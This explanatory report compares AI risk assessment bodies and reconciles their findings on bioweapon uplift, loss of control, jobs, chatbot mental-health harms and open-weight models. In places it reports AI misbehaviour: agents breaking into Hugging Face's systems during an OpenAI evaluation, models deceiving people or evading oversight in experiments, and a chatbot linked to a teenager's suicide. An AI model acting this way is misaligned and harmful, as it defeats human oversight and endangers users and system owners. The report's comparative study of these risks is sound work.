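# Reconciling conflicting findings from multiple scientific assessment bodies on AI risk

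## Which bodies assess AI risk, and how do they work?

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows, to inform decision-makers. Governments have relied on such reports for decades in climate policy, ozone protection, chemical safety and medicine. The practice is much newer for advanced AI. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim report on the safety of the most capable systems in May 2024, and several other bodies have since taken up similar work. The two most prominent are the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio still chairs, and a scientific panel of the United Nations. The European Union has a panel attached to its AI law, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes analyses, and several countries run institutes that test AI models directly.

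The bodies that assess AI risk were designed separately. They answer to different authorities, cover different risks and accept different kinds of evidence, so their findings can differ even when every expert has done careful work. A government official comparing two of their reports needs to know how much of the difference comes from the science and how much from the rules the experts had to follow.

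### What counts as an assessment

In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that established the UN panel, the UN General Assembly called for scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". This wording is the closest to an official definition. An assessment body, then, is a panel or institute that produces such assessments under a stated mandate. Its evidence base is the studies, data and test results that it admitted and relied on.

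Assessing evidence involves more than conducting a single study. The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study which found that the length of software tasks the leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The researchers only had to measure this trend, but assessors also have to ask whether the tasks resemble real work, whether other measurements agree, and how far they can extend the trend. The panel stated its own projection conditionally: if the rate holds, AI systems will soon finish tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

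A model test is narrower still. Testers give one version of one model a set of tasks under chosen conditions and record what it does. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result is mostly about hazard, meaning something able to cause harm. Risk also includes how likely and how severe the harm is at real exposure. Estimating these requires evidence from outside the test, such as how many people would try to develop such weapons and what other obstacles they would face.

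A policy recommendation goes further by telling a government what to do. Both of the big AI bodies have rules against this. The Safety Report stays neutral on policy, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". However, in its 2026 report the panel called a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, states and scientists "one promising option", which comes close to advice in favour of its own host.

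### The climate panel as a point of comparison

People usually judge the newer bodies against the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. Its members are 195 governments. In plenary sessions they decide what the reports will cover and elect a scientific bureau, which picks authors from nominees put forward by governments and observer organisations. The authors, who are unpaid, assess published research and revise their drafts after rounds of comment from experts and governments. Governments then accept the full report as a whole, without editing it, but they review the short summary for policymakers much more strictly. Delegates and lead authors meet, often for a week or more, to go through it line by line. The delegates must agree to every sentence by consensus, and the authors can reject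 wording that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments that have approved every line find it hard to disown the result later, but the process is slow. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a 2026 article by a former negotiator for developing countries, an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has grown more difficult as climate change has become more politicised.

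The AI bodies resemble the IPCC partly by design. The UK government said the Safety Report's guiding principles were inspired by the practices of bodies such as the IPCC, and the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN's AI panel with the IPCC. But neither AI body adopted the IPCC's practice of having governments approve the text, which gives the IPCC's summaries most of their political weight.

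### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and agreed to support a shared report on the science of AI risk. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award laureate, to chair it. The interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). The second full report followed in February 2026.

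The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures for the first report, gives the chair the final say on that report's scope, writers and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel of people nominated by governments and international organisations comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring its members to agreement. If they fail, the chair decides, though members who still disagree may have their view noted in the report. The government meant to review these procedures before any later report. In the second report, Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while the disclaimer still assigns ultimate responsibility to the chair. The two arrangements might differ in practice if there were a serious disagreement.

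More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, and the writers took up comments "where appropriate". The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies whose products the report assesses could comment on it before publication, though they had no vote.

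The advisory panel makes the report international. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. Some nominees are university scientists and others hold public office. The UK government's list of members for the *International AI Safety Report*, for example, includes a computing professor from São Paulo and Canada's chief science adviser. According to that list, members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries. Still, the panel gave only technical feedback, and much of the organisation behind the report is British. The Crown owns the copyright, and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes the report as a UK government commission with a secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, although staff at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded,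 share the work.

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task. The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They did so partly to complement the UN panel, so the missing chapter on bias does not mean they judged bias to have become less serious.

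The rules on evidence are looser than the IPCC's. Because the field moves quickly, the 2024 principles allow sources without peer review if they are "high-quality". The principles don't define that term, so writers decide case by case whether a preprint or a company's own test report is good enough. The team also publishes shorter Key Updates between editions. According to the AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the second update covered risk management and technical safeguards and came out a few months before the 2026 report.

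### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and continue to do so afterwards.

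Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men, by 117 votes to two, for terms that run to February 2029. The United States and Paraguay voted against, as Digital Watch reported in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Like Bengio, panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf worked on the Safety Report, advising on its 2026 edition.

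The panel's members control the text. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, which handles logistics and support, but the UN does not review or approve the findings. The editors report to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administration. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, provided money or in-kind support.

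This independence was a contested compromise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while the Global North opposed any channel of government influence. The negotiators could not settle the matter, so they left the resolution vague and did not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such rules. The negotiators agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

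The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used "broad consensus" for its first report, meaning that members affirm general agreement with the findings but don't have to endorse every point. This is a weaker guarantee than the IPCC's line-by-line approval, but much faster to obtain. The panel finished the report, which it called preliminary, about three months after first meeting, with one three-day session in person and more than 60 online sessions.

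The mandate covers opportunities and impacts as well as risks, so the report discusses health, farming, jobs, human rights, children and the many languages that AI serves badly. The Assembly confined the panel to the non-military domain, and the panel interprets this as excluding chemical and biological misuse wherever a military matter is involved. The resolution sets no criteria for which research the panel may use. The report's reference list includes journal articles, preprints, technical reports by AI companies, and news stories from Reuters and the Associated Press. This mix is similar to the Safety Report's, and the list includes the Safety Report itself.

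Besides the annual report, the panel can issue thematic briefs when it sees a need. It released the first on 21 September 2026, about an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) broke into the computers of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an "advance unedited version". In November, the UN Innovation Network listed a brief on a second subject, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which covers what countries need to benefit from AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. It is therefore worth checking whether a minister who cites "the UN panel" is citing a report that 40 people worked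 through together or a quick response to events.

### The EU panel and the OECD

The EU's scientific panel helps enforce the AI Act. Under Article 68, the European Commission selects experts to advise its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The experts must have no ties to AI providers, and in 2025 the Commission set out to recruit 60 of them for renewable two-year terms. They help develop methods for evaluating models and advise on which models carry "systemic risk", a legal category that brings extra duties for the developer. They can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model.

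An alert of this kind concerns one product and one legal threshold, and its purpose is to start an investigation, so it is not an assessment in the sense used here. The panel's broader opinions could come closer. Unlike other bodies, the panel's experts can ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer. They must keep that information confidential, so some of their evidence may never become public. If the panel disagrees with the Safety Report, outsiders may be unable to see why.

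The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, has no single AI panel. Its staff and expert groups publish papers, databases of AI incidents and scales of AI capability, and committees of government delegates commonly approve the papers before release. Governments can therefore influence the text, though without the IPCC's formal sentence-by-sentence session. Other assessments also use OECD work. Bengio and colleagues drew on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for the scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 Safety Report, so a scenario that appears in both that report and the OECD's research comes from a single piece of work.

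### National institutes

Unlike all of these, national institutes produce evidence as well as judging it. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. It is part of a government department and tests models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before the developer releases them. The American counterpart, named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025, is part of the Department of Commerce and works on standards and on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is instead a network of existing universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes, and its members mostly publish in their own names.

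These institutes' findings depend on which models they can access, which is a political matter. *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reported that OpenAI limited an initial preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before the model's public launch in July 2026 because the US government had asked for a chance to assess its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The US government also asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute, but had dropped that request by October, according to *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026).

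Their methods can also be unpublished. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but declined to publish it. An international panel can cite a result from an unpublished framework, but it cannot check whether another institute testing the same model was measuring the same thing.

### The rules side by side

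| Body | Who appoints | Who controls the text | Scope | Evidence admitted | Publication cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments elect a bureau, which picks the authors | Authors for the full report; governments approve the summary line by line | Climate change | Published research, mostly peer-reviewed | Six to seven years |
| International AI Safety Report | The UK commissioned the chair, who picks the writers; governments and organisations nominate advisers | Chair and writing team | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | "High-quality" sources, with or without peer review | About yearly, with Key Updates between editions |
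| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Existing research; no stated test of quality | Annual report, plus briefs as needed |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The experts, for their own opinions and alerts | General-purpose models under the AI Act | Research, plus company information obtained through the Commission | No fixed cycle |
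| OECD | OECD staff convene expert groups | Staff and experts draft; government committees commonly approve | AI policy, incidents, capabilities, economic effects | Research, official statistics, incident reports | Continuous |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | The institute, inside a ministry | Security risks of advanced models | Its own tests, some on unreleased models, and research | No fixed cycle |
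| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US Department of Commerce | The center, inside the department | Standards and national security risks | Its own tests and material from companies | No fixed cycle |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Member institutions | Mostly the individual members | AI safety and development | Members' research and tests | No fixed cycle |

Publication dates also affect what the reports cover. The UN panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum where it presents its work, which will be held in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The General Assembly may then consider whether to continue the panel, during a review in its 82nd session. The Safety Report appears to have no announced date for a third edition. Its first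 two editions came out shortly before the AI summits in Paris and India, and the next summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the Swiss communications office. If the third edition also comes out shortly before the summit, the two reports will appear within weeks of each other. The current Safety Report, however, dates from February 2026, months before the Hugging Face break-in, while the UN panel's September brief is almost entirely about the break-in.

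## Where do the AI assessments differ?

The two big international reports both discuss biological misuse, loss of control, jobs and open-weight models. Neither group of experts contradicts the other on any of these subjects. Their wording differs constantly, though, so a reader comparing individual sentences can easily see a dispute where there is none.

Most of the differences come from what each group set out to cover, how much weight it gave the same evidence, or when it stopped collecting evidence. A few may reflect real differences between countries. Two assessments contradict each other only if they make statements about the same thing at the same point in time that cannot both be true.

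Different cut-off dates explain the simplest cases. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues relied on evidence published before December 2025 and put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose charts run to spring 2026, put it at over a billion. The figures can both be right because they cover different periods. The panel could also describe Mythos, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025, then fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. The Safety Report's discussion of cyberattacks predates that increase.

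### Biological misuse

Both groups think AI can supply some of the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, and neither claims to know how much this adds to the real danger. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the subject one entry in a list of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The panel wrote that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making and using engineered pathogens, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood".

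Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That result measures knowledge. To find out whether the knowledge helps anyone, researchers run "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. A realistic experiment could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks. Earlier uplift studies found small effects or none, but a more recent one, which used AI systems without their safeguards, found substantial help. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed" and think larger studies are needed to confirm the recent results.

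The panel words its claim about the expertise threshold somewhat more firmly than that, which is a difference of emphasis, and it names none of the studies behind the claim. The panel's discussion is shorter mostly because it reads its non-military mandate as excluding part of the subject. The shorter length does not indicate that its members think the danger is small.

A Chinese assessment reached much the same conclusion. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models in 2025. According to the newsletter Import AI, they found that AI systems had become good enough to pose "some non-trivial" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

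### Loss of control

Of the four subjects, the two texts seem to disagree most about loss of control, but they address different questions. In February, Bengio and colleagues assessed how large the risk is now, writing, "Current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks." In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described how the risk is changing, warning that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people grant them more agency.

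The Safety Report and the panel also describe different events. In the Safety Report, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The panel wrote more loosely of "losing control of one or more AI agents", which could include an agent that ignores its instructions for a few hours before somebody shuts it down.

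Much of the laboratory evidence is similar, and both groups describe models that deceived people or evaded oversight in experiments. Bengio and colleagues add that these models typically fail in basic ways or get caught, and that current models cannot reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. They also report sharp disagreement among experts, some of whom regard human extinction as plausible while others dismiss such outcomes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions neither these qualifications nor the disagreement in its section on agents, where it focuses on the weakness of present oversight. The panel's summary of its report, published on its website, gives as its "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, while Bengio and colleagues wrote that safeguards are improving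 but still have significant limitations. A government could quote either statement accurately, but the two would leave its audience with quite different impressions.

The assessments give different doubling times for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, but the figures are compatible because they cover different periods. Bengio and colleagues report an average of seven months since 2019, while the panel's chart shows the doubling time falling to 4.6 months after October 2024. Both figures come from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

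The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with the February Safety Report. In announcing the brief, the panel described the break-in as a case of key risk factors for loss of control coming together. The two texts would nearly contradict each other if they described the same models, but Bengio and colleagues were writing about systems from 2025. Under the Safety Report's definition, such an incident also doesn't count as loss of control if the developer regains control of its agents afterwards, though it is still a serious failure of oversight.

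### Jobs

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports "roughly 15% relative employment declines" among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those where AI can do or assist with many of the tasks. It also cites Danish data that show effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions.

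That may be true, but these two findings don't establish it. The American figure compares young workers in particular occupations with other workers, while the Danish one covers employment in general. Bengio and colleagues cite a national study from the United States that also found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. The two countries therefore look alike on overall employment, and the panel offers no Danish figure for young workers in particular occupations to compare with the American one.

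Later studies fit the same pattern. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, the Stanford researchers behind the 15% figure, updated their work in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find that AI was displacing workers across the economy.

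A 19% gap can exist while total employment stays flat. Suppose, as a hypothetical, the comparison group is young people in less exposed occupations.

| Group | Jobs before | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, exposed occupations | 100 | 90 |
| Older workers, exposed occupations | 900 | 910 |
| All workers, exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed occupations | 100 | 111 |

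A researcher who counts everyone in the exposed occupations finds no change, while one who compares the two groups of young people finds that 90 is 19% less than 111. Both are correct. Young people in exposed occupations lost only 10% of their jobs in this example. The rest of the gap comes from growth elsewhere, so it would be wrong to report that "AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs".

The Banque de France reported in October 2026, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. One would expect this early on. If a company with 1,000 employees cuts its yearly hiring of young people from 50 to 40, that hiring falls by a fifth, but the missing ten are only 1% of its staff, and a few postponed retirements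 would hide them.

Canada may be different. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring fell there too, but it also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. If the last cell of the table were 90 instead of 111, the gap would vanish, although young people as a whole would be worse off. That would suggest that the job market is weak for beginners generally, for some reason other than AI. Canada and the United States may really differ, or the Canadian study might have found a gap if it had used the Stanford team's groups and method. The published numbers are not enough to tell which is true; somebody would need to apply one method to both countries.

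Both international reports are more cautious about the future than the argument over young workers might suggest. Bengio and colleagues describe some economists who expect modest effects and others who expect wages and employment to fall sharply if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. The panel found that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of the effects. Its forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output rises tenfold and labour's share of income falls from about 60% towards zero.

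The clearest inconsistency on jobs is within the UN report. In the executive summary, the panel wrote that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, it wrote that roughly 60% of *American* employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The difference is probably an editing mistake, but a minister's speechwriter is likely to read the summary first.

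### Chatbots and mental health

The two reports come closest to contradicting each other on chatbots and mental health, a subject that gets less attention. Bengio and colleagues found "no clear evidence" that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI referred to "documented cases of serious harm including death" when discussing AI companions and the use of chatbots for mental health advice.

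Bengio and colleagues asked for systematic studies that could separate cause from coincidence. People who are already unwell may use chatbots more. About 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, and some of them would have come to harm even without a chatbot. The panel, by contrast, drew on individual cases. It recounts the congressional testimony of a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, which urged him in its last messages to "come home". It also cites lawsuits, as well as research that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions.

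The panel was mostly careful in its wording, writing that the behaviour "has been linked to" deaths and that plaintiffs "allege" a connection. If "documented harm" means that the chatbot contributed to a particular death, such harm can exist without evidence about users in general. A court could decide one family's case without settling the statistical question. Still, a regulator who read only the Safety Report would probably see a topic for further research, while one who read only the UN report would see a reason to act.

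### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Both groups agree that such models let people with few resources adapt AI to their needs and keep control of sensitive data, but that nobody can recall the weights after release and users can remove the safeguards. They agree partly because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Safety Report when it discusses malicious use of open models.

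The panel is more enthusiastic about the benefits of open-source AI and more pessimistic about the defences against misuse. It calls open-source AI "a critical pillar of the modern technological landscape" and gives examples from farming and medical imaging in poorer countries. But in a table comparing types of model, it rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none".

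Bengio and colleagues describe some partial defences. Filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than safeguards added after training. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it reported that even versions it had retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability. Bengio and colleagues also warn that nobody knows how well such measures work against real attackers. So the two groups differ in emphasis, though "almost none" is harsher than the evidence in the Safety Report supports.

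The assessments also use the term "open source" differently. Bengio and colleagues point out that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and code. The panel makes the same distinction in its table, but then discusses open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen in a box headed "Open-source artificial intelligence". There it praises the "structural transparency" of such systems, which fits models with published training data much better than models without it.

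Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, and Chinese readers noticed the panel's account of them. Fudan University's largely favourable commentary, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), singles out Qwen and DeepSeek as "an important force" in the worldwide supply of open models. Governments have published their own tests of how good these models are.

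### American and Chinese tests of Chinese models

In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) judged that the model lagged about eight months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek estimated a smaller gap, writing in its technical paper that V4 trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months", according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

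CAISI based its figure on the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (sets of test questions) in five fields, which it combined using a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results, weighted each field equally, and compared the abilities of Chinese and American models over time. On its scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

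The gap depends heavily on which tests are used. On three mathematics competitions and a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored an average of three percentage points below GPT-5.5. On three other tests (abstract puzzles, moving software from one programming language to another, and hacking challenges), it scored an average of about 35 points below. None of those three tests appears in DeepSeek's report, and two use questions that are not public.

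There are at least two possible explanations. DeepSeek V4 may have seen the answers to public tests during training, a problem the UN panel also describes, or the company may have concentrated on mathematics and science, leaving the model weaker at long practical tasks. CAISI's results don't distinguish between these explanations. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, which guards against selecting tests that made DeepSeek look bad, although it had developed two of the three tests with the widest gaps itself. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the graduate-level science questions to rule out errors in its own set-up. It did not report doing so for the other tests, and it notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. The main disagreement is about which tests represent a model's ability.

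An earlier Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, showed the same pattern when CAISI tested it in November 2025. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics competition (93.1% to 91.8%) but much lower on a set of hacking challenges (40% to 73.5%).

Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test the earlier model's successor, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test does not show whether those safeguards would have stopped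 them.

Chinese evaluators have mostly asked different questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updates the Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessment of risks from leading models. The laboratory's framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may release a green-zone model with routine monitoring, should add safeguards and restrict release for a yellow-zone model, and should suspend work on a red-zone model until they have reduced the risk. A model eight months behind the frontier could be in any of these zones, so the Chinese ratings don't conflict with American estimates of how far a model lags.

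Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* lists the four subjects it covers as cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. None of the nine benchmarks on which CAISI published DeepSeek V4's scores covered biological or chemical weapons. However, CAISI tested whether Kimi K2 Thinking repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which is not one of Concordia's four subjects. It found that the model repeated about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

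Direct comparison would be most useful for the tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government research institute. In July 2025 it published safety results for 15 models, including two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute has found high risks in Chinese models but has reported most of its results without naming the models, so outsiders can't tell whether American and Chinese testers found the same weaknesses in the same model. AI Safety in China reported that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory and chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety, has suggested exploring mutual recognition of test results. For now, the sharpest published disagreement is between CAISI and a company over how far behind the company is.

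### What counts as AI

The bodies define AI differently. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traced the wording through four official texts. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. In 2023 it dropped both phrases and referred to "explicit or implicit objectives", from which the system infers how to produce its outputs. The EU's AI Act of 2024 follows the newer OECD text but restores "designed to operate". The UN panel wrote of "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers.

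Salvaggio objects that this definition "studiously avoids reference to the humans who develop and train these models". On this view, words such as "perceive" and "experience" make AI sound like a creature with a will of its own, and governments that adopt the wording will find it harder to hold companies responsible.

The criticism is fair to that one passage but less convincing about the report as a whole. Elsewhere the panel wrote that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", a line Salvaggio acknowledges, and that private firms make many of the important choices about training data, safeguards and release. The OECD's member governments had also removed the human source of the objectives from their definition three years earlier, and the EU did not put it back. The panel's definition also has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it, whereas the EU's helps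 decide which products the law covers, so a change of wording there can create or remove a company's legal duties.

Salvaggio's second complaint, which matters more for comparing assessments, is that the panel tends to illustrate harms with large language models and benefits with other kinds of AI. The panel says its main topic is general-purpose AI, yet its chapter on science, health, education and farming attributes the measurable gains to "purpose-built, task-specific AI". A reader who weighs those benefits against the risks of chatbots and agents is partly comparing different technologies. The Safety Report avoids some of this problem by limiting itself to general-purpose AI, but it defines that category broadly. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, because researchers can adapt it to many tasks.

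The term "systemic risk" causes more practical trouble. In the AI Act, it is the legal category for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread AI use across society, such as those on jobs and human autonomy, and put biological weapons under malicious use. An EU official who searched the report for "systemic risks" would find several pages on employment and almost nothing on the dangers that the AI Act's rules for these models mainly address.

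## Why do competent panels reach different conclusions?

The reasons competent panels disagree are easier to see in older fields than in AI, where the assessments are new and have seldom contradicted each other outright. The table lists six causes, roughly in the order they arise during an assessment.

| Cause | Example from AI | Could more data remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different question | The Safety Report's writers assessed how large the risk of losing control of AI is now; the UN panel described how it is changing | No. The panels would have to agree on a question |
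| Different evidence admitted | CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 partly on questions that are not public and that do not appear in DeepSeek's own report | Often, if both sides can see the data |
| Different weight given to the same studies | Both international reports describe models that deceived people in experiments, but only the Safety Report adds that the models usually failed or got caught | Partly. Better studies leave less room for judgement |
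| Different threshold for a finding | On chatbots and mental health, the Safety Report's writers wanted systematic studies; the UN panel drew on individual cases | Only if the evidence becomes strong enough to pass both thresholds |
| Different values | How far the benefits of open-weight models in poorer countries outweigh the risk of misuse | No |
| Different members or sponsors | A US government body put DeepSeek eight months behind the frontier; the company put itself three to six months behind | No, but open data let outsiders check for bias |

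All six played a part in a dispute over a weedkiller that has lasted more than ten years.

### Glyphosate: hazard against risk

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup and the most widely used herbicide in the world. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed it later that year and saw no grounds for classifying it as a carcinogen. In 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses relevant to its assessment.

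The usual explanation is that IARC assesses hazard while regulators assess risk. IARC defines a cancer hazard as anything "capable of causing cancer under some circumstances" (quoted on Bayer's website). Bleach in a locked cupboard, for example, is a hazard but poses little risk. IARC names hazards even when the present risk is very low, because new uses or unforeseen exposures could raise it. Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, objects that IARC therefore counts evidence that has little to do with the amounts people actually encounter.

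The agencies also considered exposure in different groups of people. According to *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019), the EPA mainly considered the general public, who swallow traces of glyphosate in food, while IARC also considered people who spray it for a living, some of whom get drenched when a backpack sprayer leaks. The substances they assessed differed too. The EPA concentrated on pure glyphosate, but people spray commercial products that contain other ingredients, including surfactants that help the chemical get into plants and can also help it get into human cells. Benbrook thinks IARC would probably not have called glyphosate a probable carcinogen if it had limited its assessment as the regulators did.

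Both conclusions could therefore be right. A product might harm people who spray it every week for years without harming people who eat traces of it in bread.

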